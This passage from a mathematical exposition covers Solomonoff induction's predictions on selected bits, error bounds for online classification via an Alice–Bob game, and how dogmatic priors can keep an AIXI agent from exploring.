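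Andreev and Kumok also prove a related result that makes the limit easier to believe. Let $S(x)$ be the total of $m$ over $x$ and all its extensions, and let $a$ be the measure that starts at 1 and divides its probability at each step between the two continuations in proportion to $S$. Since $S(x0)+S(x1)=S(x)-m(x)$, the quantity $S(x)/a(x)$ falls by exactly $m(x)/a(x)$ at each step. It starts at no more than 1 and can't go below zero, so the ratios $m/a$ along any sequence add up to at most 1 and must go to zero. However, computing the exact proportions requires knowing which programs halt. $M$ is defined without that information, and along some sequences the ratios $m/M$ go to zero so slowly that their sum is infinite.

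Lattimore and colleagues cite the 2010 note as a private communication. Andreev and Kumok received a copy from Miller and state the same result, but Bruno Bauwens and German Kuznetsov report in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* that they found no public version. The convergence no longer depends on the note, since Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove it differently for any pattern that a program can check. The 2011 proof also has an error in its last displayed limit, which gives the wrong bit a probability tending to 1, although the bound just before it forces the limit to be 0.

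Suppose the odd bits are coin tosses. For most strings of $n$ tosses, $K$ is about $n+K(n)$, and $M$ of the history is of order $2^{-n}$. The wrong copy then has a probability of order $2^{-K(n)}$, the same order that $M$ assigned to a 1 after a run of 0s. If the constant factor is one, this probability is at least about one in a million at the thousandth pair.

The proof uses totality to find a program's first contradiction, because $f$ must halt on every earlier part of the output. Lattimore and colleagues then weaken the condition. The rule may run forever on some strings, as long as it halts on every beginning of the actual sequence, whether or not it makes a prediction there. In their example, the sequence alternates between programs that halt with some output and the first bit of each program's output. To predict the bit, $f$ runs the program. On other strings, the program might never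 halt, so this $f$ is not total.

To handle such rules, the proof lists a contradiction only after $f$ has answered on everything before it in the program's output. Some programs are never listed because $f$ gets stuck on their output. Omitting them does not affect the proof, because the wrong continuation $x\bar b$ differs from the actual sequence only in its last bit, so $f$ answers on all of $x$.

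### Expecting an end that never comes

The shortfall of $M(0\mid x)+M(1\mid x)$ below 1 belongs to programs that print $x$ and then nothing more. When a computable measure generates the sequence, the shortfall goes to zero, because $M$'s predictions approach probabilities that sum to 1. Lattimore and colleagues built a copying sequence on which it doesn't:

$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}M(\omega_{2n}\mid\omega_{<2n})<1.$$

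Their construction starts with a finite string $z$ after which $M$ puts nearly all its weight on the sequence ending. To build $z$, we fix a number $n$ and begin with the empty string. We run all programs for longer and longer, adding up the weight of those that print each of the two possible continuations. Whenever one continuation has weight above $2^{-n}$, we append the other bit to the string. This resembles Putnam's way of defeating a computable predictor, except that it eventually stops adding bits. Each step leaves behind a branch with weight above $2^{-n}$. The branches exclude one another and their weights sum to at most 1, so there are fewer than $2^n$ steps. Neither continuation of the final string, $z$, has weight above $2^{-n}$.

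But $z$ itself has much more weight than that. A program that contains $n$ can follow the same procedure and print each bit of $z$ as soon as it is fixed. After the last bit the program goes on watching for a continuation to cross the threshold, which never happens, so it prints nothing more. This program gives $M(z)$ a value of at least a constant times $2^{-K(n)}$, and therefore

$$M(0\mid z)+M(1\mid z)\ \le\ C\cdot2^{\,1-n+K(n)}.$$

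$K(n)$ grows only about as fast as $2\log_2 n$. If $C=1$ and $n=20$, the right-hand side is about 0.0008, so $M$ assigns more than 99.9% probability to nothing following $z$.

To get an infinite sequence, put strings of this kind one after another, each with a larger $n$ than the last. Placing a string $u$ in front of a string $y$ changes the value of $M$ by a limited factor that depends only on $u$. Up to constants,

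$$2^{-K(u)}M(y)\ \le\ M(uy)\ \le\ 2^{K(\ell(u))}M(y),$$

where $\ell(u)$ is the length of $u$. The left inequality holds because a program for $u$ followed by a program for $y$ prints $uy$. For the right one, take a program that prints $uy$ and delete the first $\ell(u)$ bits of its output. Once the earlier strings are fixed, so is this factor, and a large enough $n$ for the next string outweighs it. Again and again along the resulting sequence, the combined probability that $M$ gives to a 0 or a 1 comes as close to zero as one likes.

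Suppose every bit of this sequence is written twice. A program that prints the first $k$ bits of the original sequence and then nothing more can be converted, with a fixed number of extra bits, into one that prints the first $k-1$ bits twice and the $k$-th bit once, and then nothing more. The new program stops printing in the middle of a pair. So at infinitely many positions in the doubled sequence, after the first bit of a pair, $M$ gives at least some fixed positive probability to the sequence ending there. If that fixed probability were 0.1, $M$'s probability for the correct copy would be 0.9 or less infinitely often. The actual value depends on the universal computer.

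At each such position, the next bit eliminates the programs that had stopped producing output. Programs that stop later have enough weight to replace them, so $M$ can keep assigning non-negligible probability to the sequence ending, no matter how long it continues.

Even so, $M$ eventually always gives the correct copy a higher probability than the wrong bit. Any program that prints the history up to the middle of a pair can be modified to keep only its odd-numbered output bits and print each one twice. The new program prints the same history and then the correct copy, and it is longer by only a fixed number of bits. $M$'s probability for the correct copy therefore never falls below some constant $c>0$, as Lattimore and colleagues state. The wrong bit's probability goes to zero, because normalising can only raise it and even the normalised value goes to zero. Once it falls below $c$, someone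 who guesses the more probable bit makes no further mistakes on the copies.

The trouble arises when a decision depends on the size of the probability. Suppose that at a bad position $M$ gives 0.3 to the correct copy, 0.001 to the wrong bit and 0.699 to the end of the sequence. Normalised $M$ gives the correct copy $0.3/0.301$, or about 0.997. A ticket costs 0.95 and pays 1 if the next bit is a copy. Someone who uses $M$ turns it down at this and every later bad position. Someone who uses normalised $M$ eventually buys every ticket and gains 0.05 each time. If they must bet for or against the copy at even odds, both make the right bet.

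Normalising doesn't make the predictions harder to compute. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* classes the conditional probabilities of both versions as limit computable, meaning a computer can produce estimates that converge to the right value, but with no way to tell how close they are at any point. The failure is also unlikely to occur by accident. The odd bits in the counterexample come from a procedure that works against $M$ at every step, and the probability that fair coin tosses produce a sequence on which $M$ fails is zero.

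### Does every universal semimeasure fail?

Lattimore and colleagues say that their results do not depend on the choice of universal Turing machine. Bauwens and Kuznetsov suspect, in a footnote, that the unnormalised version fails for some maximal semimeasures but not for all. A maximal semimeasure is any lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all the others.

The two statements are compatible because they concern different classes. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved that the semimeasures built from universal machines are exactly the weighted mixtures of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, and that some maximal semimeasures fall outside this class. A machine-built $M$ always gives some probability to the sequence ending. After a string of $t$ bits, that probability is at least a constant times $2^{-K(t)}$, because the machine can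 run any program until it has printed $t$ bits and then stop. A maximal semimeasure can be changed so that 0 and 1 each get exactly one half at the first step and all later probabilities are scaled in proportion. The result still dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure, but no universal machine produces it, because it gives the sequence no probability of ending at the first step.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov's footnote offers no argument, but a device from their own proofs is enough to confirm the "not for all" half for copied bits. They push weight one step forward wherever a rule leaves only one continuation. Let $y$ be a history that has obeyed the copying rule and stops in the middle of a pair, with last bit $b$. Write $W(y)$ for the total of $M$ over all strings that begin with $y$ and break the rule for the first time at their last bit. Define a new semimeasure $M'$ by

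$$M'(y)=\tfrac12\big(M(y)+W(y)\big),\quad M'(yb)=\tfrac12\big(M(y)+W(yb)\big),\quad M'(y\bar b)=\tfrac12M(y\bar b),$$

and let it equal half of $M$ on every string that has already broken the rule. The empty string gets probability 1.

The first violations that begin with $y$ are $y\bar b$ and those that begin with $yb$, so $W(y)=W(yb)+M(y\bar b)$. Therefore $M'(yb)+M'(y\bar b)=M'(y)$, and $M'$ gives no probability to the sequence ending in mid-pair. A computer can still approximate $M'$ from below, and $M'$ is at least half of $M$ on every string, which makes it maximal. The argument that the wrong bit's probability goes to zero needs only maximality, so it also holds for $M'$. Since the two bits' probabilities under $M'$ sum to 1, the correct copy's probability goes to 1 without normalising.

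So the failure comes from the weight that machine-built semimeasures keep on programs that stop producing output, not from dominance alone. But $M'$ works because its designer already knew the copying rule and built $M'$ for it, whereas normalised $M$ learns every total rule without being designed for any particular one.

### Random patterns and rules that may never answer

Lattimore and colleagues left open what happens if the pattern itself is random. For example, each even bit might copy the bit before it with probability 0.9 and differ from it otherwise, while the odd bits remain arbitrary. Ideally, normalised $M$ would give the copy a probability that approaches 0.9. Solomonoff's theorem would guarantee this if a computable source produced the odd bits as well. Without such a source, the 2011 proof does not carry over. It cuts a program off at its first violation of the rule, but here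 neither bit value violates the rule. The proof also bounds the wrong bit's probability only up to an unknown constant factor. An error by a factor of 3 is harmless when that probability tends to zero, but here it could mean a prediction of 0.7 instead of 0.9.

For 0.9 to be the right target, the odd bits may depend on everything that has happened but not on the randomness still to come. Otherwise, someone who already knows which copies will fail could choose the odd bits to hide a warning before each failure. A good predictor should then give the copy a probability near 1 or near 0, depending on the warning, rather than 0.9.

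The other open case concerns rules that sometimes run forever without answering. An example is the sequence whose $i$-th bit is 1 if the $i$-th program in an ordered list of all programs halts, and 0 if it runs forever. A simple rule predicts the 1s by running the $i$-th program and answering 1 if it halts. The rule is right whenever it answers, but at a 0 it runs forever and neither predicts nor declines to predict, so neither version of the positive theorem applies. It can't be replaced by a rule that predicts the 1s and declines at the 0s, because a program that did this would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

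The proof breaks down at the list of first contradictions. Suppose a program prints a string with 0s at positions 30 and 900, and the programs with those numbers both halt, the 900th after an hour and the 30th after a year. The first known contradiction is at position 900 until the year is up, when it moves to position 30. By then the computer has listed the longer string and can't remove it, because approximation from below only allows weights to grow. One program may then count towards many strings, so the total weight is no longer guaranteed to stay below 1.

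Lattimore and colleagues suspect that the theorem fails for such rules and ask for a proof either way. Bauwens and Kuznetsov's theorems leave both questions open because they cover only patterns that a program can decide and that hold without exception.

On the halting sequence, at least, large errors must be rare. Anyone who knows how many of the first million programs halt can reconstruct the sequence's first million bits by running all the programs until that many have stopped and marking the rest with a 0. The million and the count take at most about 80 bits to write down, so $M$'s total logarithmic loss over those positions is at most about 80 bits plus a constant, and normalising only lowers it. The predictor loses more than one bit each time it gives the bit that occurs a probability below one half, so it does this at no more than about 80 of the million positions, again plus a constant.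 The bound grows with the logarithm of the length, and it does not show whether such errors ever stop.

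## Labels for arbitrary inputs: how many errors are made

The 2011 theorem guarantees that normalised $M$ eventually predicts every bit that a total rule fixes, but it doesn't limit how many errors come first. The number of errors matters most in online classification. Inputs arrive one at a time, the predictor assigns a probability to each possible label, and the correct label is then revealed. The inputs can be arbitrary, but the labels follow a simple rule. The data form one sequence in which each input is followed by its label, and the labels are the selected bits.

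Bauwens and Kuznetsov use the example of telling black-and-white films from colour films by their video files. A short program can check whether any frame contains colour. A probability distribution over all the films people might submit would be far more complicated, and they doubt that anyone knows what a realistic one would look like. The error bound in Solomonoff's theorem grows with the complexity of both the rule and the source of films. Suppose the rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and the source takes ten billion. The bound on total squared error is then about 3.5 billion, of which the rule accounts for only 347. If no computable source produces the films, the theorem gives no bound.

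### Rates for patterns that a program can check

Bauwens and Kuznetsov's preprint, from October 2026, gives bounds that depend only on the pattern. Here a pattern is a set of allowed strings, and a program of $k$ bits decides whether any given string belongs to it. At some positions the pattern allows only one next bit. Let $e_n$ be the probability that normalised $M$ gives to the forbidden bit at such a position, and count $e_n$ as zero everywhere else. For every exponent $\gamma$ above 1, and on every infinite sequence that keeps to the pattern,

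$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}e_n^{\,\gamma}\ \le\ O\big(k^{2\gamma}\,2^{\gamma k}\big).$$

The constant inside the $O$ depends on $\gamma$ and on the universal semimeasure, but not on the pattern or the sequence. For the plain sum, with $\gamma=1$, the bound grows with the number of bits $N$:

$$\sum_{n\le N}e_n\ \le\ O\big(k^2\,2^k\,(\log N)^2(\log\log N)^2\big).$$

The exponent makes a large difference when errors shrink slowly. If the errors were 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, their sum would pass 14 within a million steps and grow without limit, while the sum of their squares would stay below 1.65.

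The first bound gives another proof that the errors go to zero. If they didn't, infinitely many of them would exceed some fixed number, say 0.1, and each would add at least 0.01 to the sum of squares, which would then be infinite. The same argument shows that the number of positions where the error exceeds 0.1 is at most 100 times the bound on the sum of squares. The 2011 theorem gave no such limit. The limit may still be huge, because ten extra bits in the program multiply the bound on squares by more than a million. Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether a bound that is polynomial in $k$ exists for general patterns.

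### The total error can grow forever

Lattimore and colleagues had suggested a stronger bound, in which the plain sum of errors might be at most a constant times $K(f)$, the complexity of the rule. A bound of this kind holds for a sequence that a program computes in full. If the program has $k$ bits, the errors add up to at most $k\ln2$ plus a constant.

For selected bits the answer is no. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that for some computable pattern there are infinitely many finite strings, of lengths $N$ that grow without limit, on which

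$$\sum_{n\le N}e_n\ \ge\ \Omega\!\left(\frac{\log N}{(\log\log N)^2}\right),$$

where $\Omega$ means "at least a positive constant times". The pattern can be as simple as "every second bit is 0", and the copying pattern of the last section works too. The complexity of either rule is a small fixed number, so no multiple of it can bound a sum that grows with $N$.

A result from the last section strengthens this to one infinite sequence. Andreev and Kumok found a sequence along which the ratios $m/M$ add up to infinity. We use its bits in the odd positions and a 0 in every even position. Suppose $x$ is the string of free bits so far. Any program that prints exactly $x$ and stops needs only a few more bits to print the whole history followed by the forbidden 1, so $M$ gives that continuation at least a constant times $m(x)$. Any program that prints the history can be modified to drop the 0s and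 print $x$, so $M$ gives the history at most a constant times $M(x)$. The error at that position is therefore at least a constant times $m(x)/M(x)$, and the errors add up to infinity.

The lower bound grows extremely slowly. With the constant set to one, it is about 1 for a million bits and about 10 for $2^{1024}$ bits, far more than anybody could ever store. The total error is also infinite only for special inputs. If a computable source produces the inputs, then that source together with the rule is a computable source for the whole sequence, and the expected total error on the labels is at most about $0.69$ times the number of bits needed to describe both. The source therefore has probability zero of producing inputs that make the total infinite. But the inputs need not be completely without pattern. Andreev and Kumok show that their sequence can record which numbers belong to a set that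 a program can list one by one, as a program can list the programs that halt.

### A game for two players

Both bounds come from a game between Alice and Bob, which Andreev and Kumok devised for their own theorem. Alice assigns a weight $w(x)$ to each finite string $x$. She can raise weights but never lower them, and their sum can't exceed 1. Bob answers each move by raising the values of a semimeasure $B$, which he can't lower either. $B$ is at most 1 on the empty string, and $B(x0)+B(x1)$ can't exceed $B(x)$. Alice wins if, after one of Bob's moves, the sum of $(w(x)/B(x))^\gamma$ over the prefixes $x$ of some sequence exceeds a target $s$.

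Alice's weights stand for $M$'s mistakes. When the pattern forbids one bit after a history $x$, her weight at $x$ is the probability that $M$ gives to $x$ followed by that bit. A sequence can break a pattern for the first time only once, so these weights add up to at most 1. Alice runs all programs for longer and longer and raises her weights as output appears, so she doesn't need to look at Bob's moves.

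Suppose Bob has a winning strategy that a computer can carry out. Then a computer can approximate $B$ from below, so $M$ dominates $B$ with a constant of about $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the complexity of the pattern. Bob can also send everything that reaches $x$ on to the one allowed bit. $M$'s error at $x$ is then at most about $2^K$ times $w(x)/B(x)$, so Bob's bound on his ratios gives a bound on $M$'s errors. The exponential in $k$ comes from the factor $2^K$.

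The roles reverse for the lower bound. Bob now raises his values blindly, as a computer approximates $M$ from below, and Alice plays to win. A computer can then approximate her weights too, so $M$ must assign the forbidden bits at least a fixed fraction of those weights.

### One round with numbers

Let $\gamma=1$ and the target be 1. If Alice had to place all her weights at once, Bob could divide his flow in proportion to the weight beyond each branch, and no sum would exceed 1. Because she can hold some weight back, she can force a sum above 1.

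Alice starts by putting ¼ on the string 0 and ¼ on 00, which leaves her ½ in reserve. Suppose Bob sends 0.4 to 0. At most 0.4 can then reach 00, so both ratios are at least $0.25/0.4=0.625$. Their sum is at least 1.25, so Alice wins. Bob loses in the same way if he sends any amount below ½ to 0.

If he instead sends 0.6 to the string 0, at most 0.4 remains for the string 1. Alice puts her reserve of ½ there, so the ratio is at least 1.25 and she wins again. She also wins if he sends any other amount above ½ to the string 0.

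That leaves exactly ½. Bob must also pass all of it on to 00, because otherwise the sum along 00 would already exceed 1. Alice puts her reserve on 01. Bob may raise the flow into 0 to the full unit, but he has already committed ½ to 00, so at most ½ can reach 01. The ratio is at least ¼ at 0 and at least 1 at 01, so the sum is again at least 1.25.

Alice wins because of her reserve. Bob can make her ratios at 0 small by sending a lot of flow there, but he then can't use that flow for 1. Andreev and Kumok apply this threat recursively, replacing a single weight with a whole copy of an earlier strategy. Each repetition raises the total Alice can force, and although the gains shrink, the total grows without bound. Bauwens and Kuznetsov calculate how long the strings must be. To raise a total of $s$ by about $2^{-4s}$, Alice needs about $5s$ extra bits. Reaching $s$ therefore takes strings whose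 length is exponential in $s$, so on strings of $N$ bits she can force a total of order $\log N$. Her strategy depends on $N$, so she loses a factor of $2^{K(N)}$ when $M$ takes Bob's place. For lengths such as $2^{64}$ or $2^{1024}$, where the exponent is itself a power of two, this factor is at most of order $(\log\log N)^2$, which gives the lower bound.

### Why Bob can control the squares

Bob's strategy for exponents above 1 starts from an easier task. For a fixed whole number $C$, he must keep every sequence from passing through $C$ strings whose ratios all exceed $1/C$. Whenever $C$ such strings appear along one sequence, he pushes just enough flow through them to bring one of the ratios down to $1/C$.

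Bob never runs out of flow. The excess at $x$ is the amount by which $w(x)$ exceeds $B(x)/C$. A push of size $\delta$ raises $B$ by $\delta$ at all $C$ strings in the chain, which removes an excess of $\delta/C$ from each and $\delta$ in total. Alice creates excess only by placing weight, and she has at most 1 to place, so Bob's pushes add up to at most 1. For example, with $C=2$ and Alice's opening move from before, the excess is ¼ at both 0 and 00. Bob pushes ½ to 00, which lowers both ratios to exactly ½ and removes all the excess.

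In the full strategy he does this at many levels at once. Level $i$ has threshold $2^{-i}$ and a forbidden chain of $i(i+1)2^i$ strings. With longer chains, each push removes more excess, so level $i$ uses at most $1/(i(i+1))$ of the flow, and these shares add up to 1. As a result, along any sequence at most 3 strings have ratios above ½, at most 23 above ¼, and at most 95 above ⅛.

At level $i$ there are fewer than $i(i+1)2^i$ ratios of size around $2^{-i}$, so their squares add up to about $i^2/2^i$. This shrinks quickly as $i$ grows, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov bound the total over all levels by 268. Half of Bob's flow follows Alice's weights directly, which keeps the few largest ratios at 2 or below. If the ratios are not squared, the contributions don't shrink from one level to the next. A string of $N$ bits allows about $\log N$ levels, and with chain lengths adjusted to $N$ each level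 adds about $\log N$, which gives the $(\log N)^2$ in the upper bound.

The same strategy settles the claim in the unpublished 2010 note on which the 2011 proof depended. If Alice's weights are the values $m(x)$ of the universal discrete distribution, Bob keeps the sum of the squares of $m/B$ below 268 along every sequence. Because $M$ dominates $B$, the squares of $m/M$ also have a finite sum, so $m/M$ goes to zero.

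### Classifiers and majority votes

Labelling rules allow a much better bound. Let $f$ be a classifier that gives every input the label 0 or 1. Suppose a program of $k$ bits computes it within a time limit that is itself computable and depends only on $k$ and the length of the input. For every $\gamma$ above 1 and any inputs in any order, the errors on the labels satisfy

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}e_n^{\,\gamma}\ \le\ O\big(k^{1+\gamma}(\log k)^{2\gamma}\big).$$

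For squares, the bound is of order $k^3(\log k)^4$. If $k$ rises from 100 to 200, it grows about 14-fold, while the bound for general patterns grows by a factor of about $10^{61}$. A looser time limit makes the constant larger. Bauwens and Kuznetsov say a similar result holds for labels of any fixed length, but they don't know how to prove it for labels of arbitrary length.

The improvement comes from the halving algorithm, an old classification method for which they cite a 1988 paper by Nick Littlestone. The algorithm starts with a list of all the classifiers that a program of up to $k$ bits could compute, roughly $2^k$ of them. For each input, it predicts the label that most of them give, and once the correct label is known, it deletes every classifier that was wrong. Each mistake removes at least half of the list, so the algorithm makes at most about $k$ mistakes.

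Bob can't delete anything, because he has already committed his flow. If he divided it among $2^k$ separate games, one for each classifier, the bound would be exponential again. Bauwens and Kuznetsov instead group histories by how many labels have gone against the majority of the remaining classifiers. A history stays in the first group as long as each label matches the majority. When a label goes against it, fewer than half of the classifiers remain, and the history moves to the second group, where the majority is taken among those that remain. After at most $k$ groups, only one classifier is left.

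Bob plays one game per group and gives each about $1/k$ of his flow. His ratios are therefore about $k$ times larger, which multiplies their $\gamma$-th powers by about $k^\gamma$. A sequence passes through at most $k$ groups, so the total factor is $k^{1+\gamma}$. Bob's semimeasure no longer depends on which classifier is the true one, so a program can produce it given only $k$. Describing $k$ adds only the logarithmic factor.

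The time limit makes the list of classifiers computable. Without it, some programs would never return a label for some films, and nobody could distinguish them from slow programs. The voting also requires all classifiers to leave the inputs free and fix a bit at the same positions. General patterns may fix bits at different positions, so voting doesn't work for them.

Even for classifiers, the plain sum of errors has no bound. Bauwens and Kuznetsov's lower bound applies to a classifier that labels every input 0. If 0 means "colour", someone could submit films in an order that makes $M$'s total error on the label "colour" exceed any number, even though every film has had that label.

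### Conditioning on the inputs

The bound that Lattimore and colleagues hoped for does hold for a predictor that does not predict the films. In *On-line probability, complexity and randomness*, Chernov, Shen and colleagues study a referee who tosses a coin before each game of a tournament. Nobody has a probability distribution for what the newspapers will print between games, but an honest toss comes up heads with probability one half whatever is in that morning's paper. A formula that predicted the tosses from the morning papers would suggest cheating, but a formula that used the next day's papers would not, because those papers may report the results. The order of papers and tosses therefore matters, as order does in a chronological semimeasure.

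In this setting some events have no probability. For example, whether the first film is in colour depends entirely on whoever picks it. Chernov and colleagues give such an event an upper probability, the highest probability that someone choosing the inputs could bring about. In the film example, the event and its opposite both have upper probability 1. To build the chronological semimeasure that dominates all the others, they use a machine that picks an interactive program at random and runs it, giving the program the $n$-th input only after it has printed $n-1$ labels.

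Write $Q(y_{1:n}\,\|\,x_{1:n})$ for the probability that this universal semimeasure gives to the labels $y_{1:n}$ when the inputs are $x_{1:n}$. Its probability for the right label $y_n=f(x_n)$ is

$$p_n=\frac{Q(y_{1:n}\,\|\,x_{1:n})}{Q(y_{<n}\,\|\,x_{<n})}.$$

The denominator need not include $x_n$, because an input leaves the value unchanged. Multiply $p_1,p_2,\ldots,p_N$ together and each numerator cancels the next denominator, so only the last numerator remains. Since $1-p$ is never more than $\ln(1/p)$,

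$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}(1-p_n)\ \le\ \sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln\frac1{p_n}\ =\ \ln\frac{1}{Q(y_{1:N}\,\|\,x_{1:N})}\ \le\ k\ln 2+c.$$

Finally, the classifier $f$ defines a chronological semimeasure that gives the right labels probability 1. A program of $k$ bits describes this semimeasure, so by dominance $Q$ gives those labels probability at least a constant times $2^{-k}$. Unlike in the earlier bounds, $k$ here is the length of a program that marks its own end, and marking the end adds at most about $2\log_2 k$ bits.

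For a film classifier of 1,000 bits, the total error over all films is at most about 693 plus a constant, whatever the films are. Each time the predictor gives the right label a probability below 1/2, $Q$ loses more than half its value, so this can happen at most about 1,000 times. The bound holds without a time limit or an exponent above 1. It also holds without normalisation, because $1-p_n$ already includes any probability that $Q$ gives to no label appearing.

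### What predicting the inputs costs

The same calculation fails for $M$ because $M$ gives each film a probability. A film of perhaps billions of bits comes between one label and the next, and its probability appears in the product. The cancellations leave the probability of the entire sequence divided by the probabilities of all the films. Dominance limits how small the probability of the entire sequence can be, but bounding the errors on labels also requires knowing that $M$ doesn't give the films too much probability.

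A hypothesis that predicts the films well can outweigh one that always gives the right label, just as a hypothesis that predicted the free bits well outweighed one that got every copy right in the last section's copying example. This can't happen in a chronological mixture, which uses only the labels as evidence. Suppose one hypothesis always gives the right label, another gives it a probability of only 0.8, and they start with equal weights. After 100 films the odds are about five billion to one in favour of the first, however well the second would have predicted the films.

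The full $M$ also contains corrected versions of such hypotheses, but on some incomputable inputs the weight keeps moving to programs that have predicted the recent films well, and each of these programs gives a little probability to a wrong label. The lower bound shows that these errors can add up without limit. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that, on the same classifier and inputs, $M$'s total error can exceed any bound while the chronological version's total error stays below a constant.

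The chronological predictor does not predict which film comes next. This does not make its labelling worse, but neither predictor has a guarantee for films that nobody submits. Suppose everyone submits modern films, and two classifiers agree on all of them but differ on tinted silent films, in which each frame is a single colour. One calls them colour and the other black-and-white. If the wrong classifier is 5 bits shorter, the odds in its favour start at 32 to 1 and are the same after a million modern films, by the same reasoning as for the symbol that followed an unobserved 1. The limit of $k\ln2$ plus a constant still holds, because it counts only labels that somebody reveals. The predictor will give the wrong label for tinted films about 32 times the probability of the right one until someone submits a tinted film and reveals its right label.

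## The door an AIXI agent never opens

A classifier that mislabels tinted films gets corrected as soon as somebody submits one. But an agent picks its own actions, so a false belief about an action can keep it from ever making the observation that would correct the belief.

Suppose an AIXI agent is in a room that pays a reward of 0.5 at every step. The room has a door, and if the agent leaves through it, it can't come back. Two hypotheses about the far side fit everything the agent has seen. Under the first, which has probability 60%, every step there pays 0. Under the second, which has probability 40%, every step there pays 1. The agent expects a reward of 0.5 per step if it stays and $0.6\times0+0.4\times1=0.4$ if it leaves, so it stays. Leaving later is no better, because it would still expect 0.4 per step from then on.

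After a million steps the agent's odds are still 60 to 40, because both hypotheses gave probability 1 to every reward of 0.5. For the same reason, no run of 0s could settle what follows a 1. If the far side is the good one, the agent has missed out on half a million units of reward, though all its predictions were correct.

If the agent could come back, it would look behind the door once and then choose a side, as AIXI did when it tried the right button in the two-button world. Because the door is one-way, it would learn which hypothesis is true only when it could no longer use the information.

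The outcome also depends on a very small difference in the prior. In AIXI's mixture, shortening a program by one bit doubles its weight. If the good world's program were one bit shorter on a different universal computer, that world would have a probability of 57%, and the agent would leave on the first step.

### What the agent is guaranteed to learn

AIXI does come to know the value of what it actually does. To state this precisely, let $h_{<t}$ be the history before step $t$, and let $\gamma_k\ge0$ be the weight that the agent gives to the reward at step $k$. These weights have a finite sum. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ is the weighted average of the rewards it can expect from then on:

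$$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k r_k\Big],\qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k.$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does the value. The agent estimates a policy's value using $\xi$, the universal mixture of chronological semimeasures. The estimate, $V^\pi_\xi$, is the average of the policy's values in all the environments in the mixture, weighted by the environments' posterior probabilities. The 0.4 for leaving the room is such an average.

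Let $\mu$ be the true environment and suppose that it belongs to the mixture. On-policy value convergence is the statement that

$$V^\pi_\xi(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\to0$$

with probability 1 when $\pi$ chooses the actions and $\mu$ produces the percepts. Hutter proved a version in his 2005 book, as theorem 5.36. According to Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Hutter's version shows only that the error goes to zero on average over histories, which would still allow occasional large errors on any one of them. Leike proved the stronger version.

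The proof uses the merging theorem of Blackwell and Dubins. A value is the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1, so a policy's values in two environments can't differ by more than the total variation distance between the distributions over futures that the policy produces in them. The mixture dominates $\mu$, so by the theorem the distance between their distributions goes to zero along the actual history.

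The theorem holds for every policy, but for each one it covers only the histories that policy generates. For the policy "stay", it guarantees that the agent's estimate of the value of staying approaches the true value, 0.5. For "leave at once", it guarantees that an agent on the far side learns what reward the far side gives. But the agent in the room needs to know the value of leaving while its history comes from staying, and the theorem doesn't cover that combination. If the far side is good, the agent estimates the value of leaving at 0.4 forever, although the true value is 1. As Leike points out, an agent can therefore estimate the value of its own policy correctly even when that policy is far from the best one.

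### Making every deviation look fatal

At 60 to 40, the agent's pessimism about the door is mild. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how strong it can become while the prior remains universal. For any computable policy $\pi$ and any $\varepsilon>0$, they constructed a universal mixture, called a dogmatic prior, under which AIXI follows $\pi$ as long as the expected value of doing so stays above $\varepsilon$.

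The construction begins with an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$. Define an environment $D$ that produces percepts exactly as $\xi$ does while the agent's actions agree with $\pi$. From the first action that differs, $D$ pays a reward of 0 forever. A computer can approximate $D$ from below, because it can do this for $\xi$ and can compute $\pi$ to check the actions. The new mixture is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12 D+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

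It contains a fixed fraction of $\xi$, so it still dominates every environment that $\xi$ dominates.

While the agent follows $\pi$, $D$ and $\xi$ give the same probability to everything it sees. The odds between them therefore stay at 1 to $\varepsilon$. Following $\pi$ has the same value under both, and by assumption that value is above $\varepsilon$. After any other action, $D$ pays nothing, and $\xi$ can promise at most 1, so the value of deviating is at most

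$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot1<\varepsilon.$$

The action that $\pi$ recommends is therefore the only optimal one. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent is 99% sure that deviating means zero reward forever. It will follow a policy that it expects to yield a reward of 0.02 per step, even if another action would in fact yield 1 per step. It deviates only when it expects almost no reward from $\pi$.

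*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends this to smaller classes of environments, which need not contain their own mixture. It pairs each environment with an altered copy that behaves identically while the agent follows $\pi$ but gives reward 0 after any deviation. The new prior moves most of each environment's weight to its copy.

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) shows this effect in a simulation of a simplified AIXI, which considers a short list of possible environments instead of all programs. The agent moves around a grid in search of a dispenser that gives a reward of 100 three times out of four. Aslanides gave the agent a high prior probability, though less than 1, that the squares next to its starting corner were traps that would give it a reward of −5 per step forever. Waiting in the corner gave −1 per step. There were no traps, but the agent stayed in the corner for the whole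 run and never received a positive reward.

If the agent in the grid could count on reaching the dispenser immediately, leaving would earn 75 per step without a trap, and the agent would prefer the corner only if it put the probability of a trap above 95%. A weaker belief in the trap is enough when the dispenser is far away or the agent doesn't know where it is.

### What remains of the claim to optimality

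In his 2005 book Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal". The dogmatic prior makes that hard to defend, because it lets AIXI imitate practically any agent. Rewards far in the future carry little weight, so AIXI only has to copy a policy $\pi$ for long enough. If each step counts for 0.99 times as much as the one before, the first 459 steps carry more than 99% of the total weight. There are finitely many histories of that length, so a low enough threshold keeps AIXI following $\pi$ on all of them. Leike and Hutter conclude that, for any computable policy and any margin, some universal prior keeps AIXI's value within that margin of the policy's in every environment.

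A well-known measure of intelligence runs into trouble for this reason. Shane Legg and Hutter defined the intelligence of a policy as its value averaged over all environments, with simpler ones weighted more:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=\sum_\nu w_\nu V^\pi_\nu.$$

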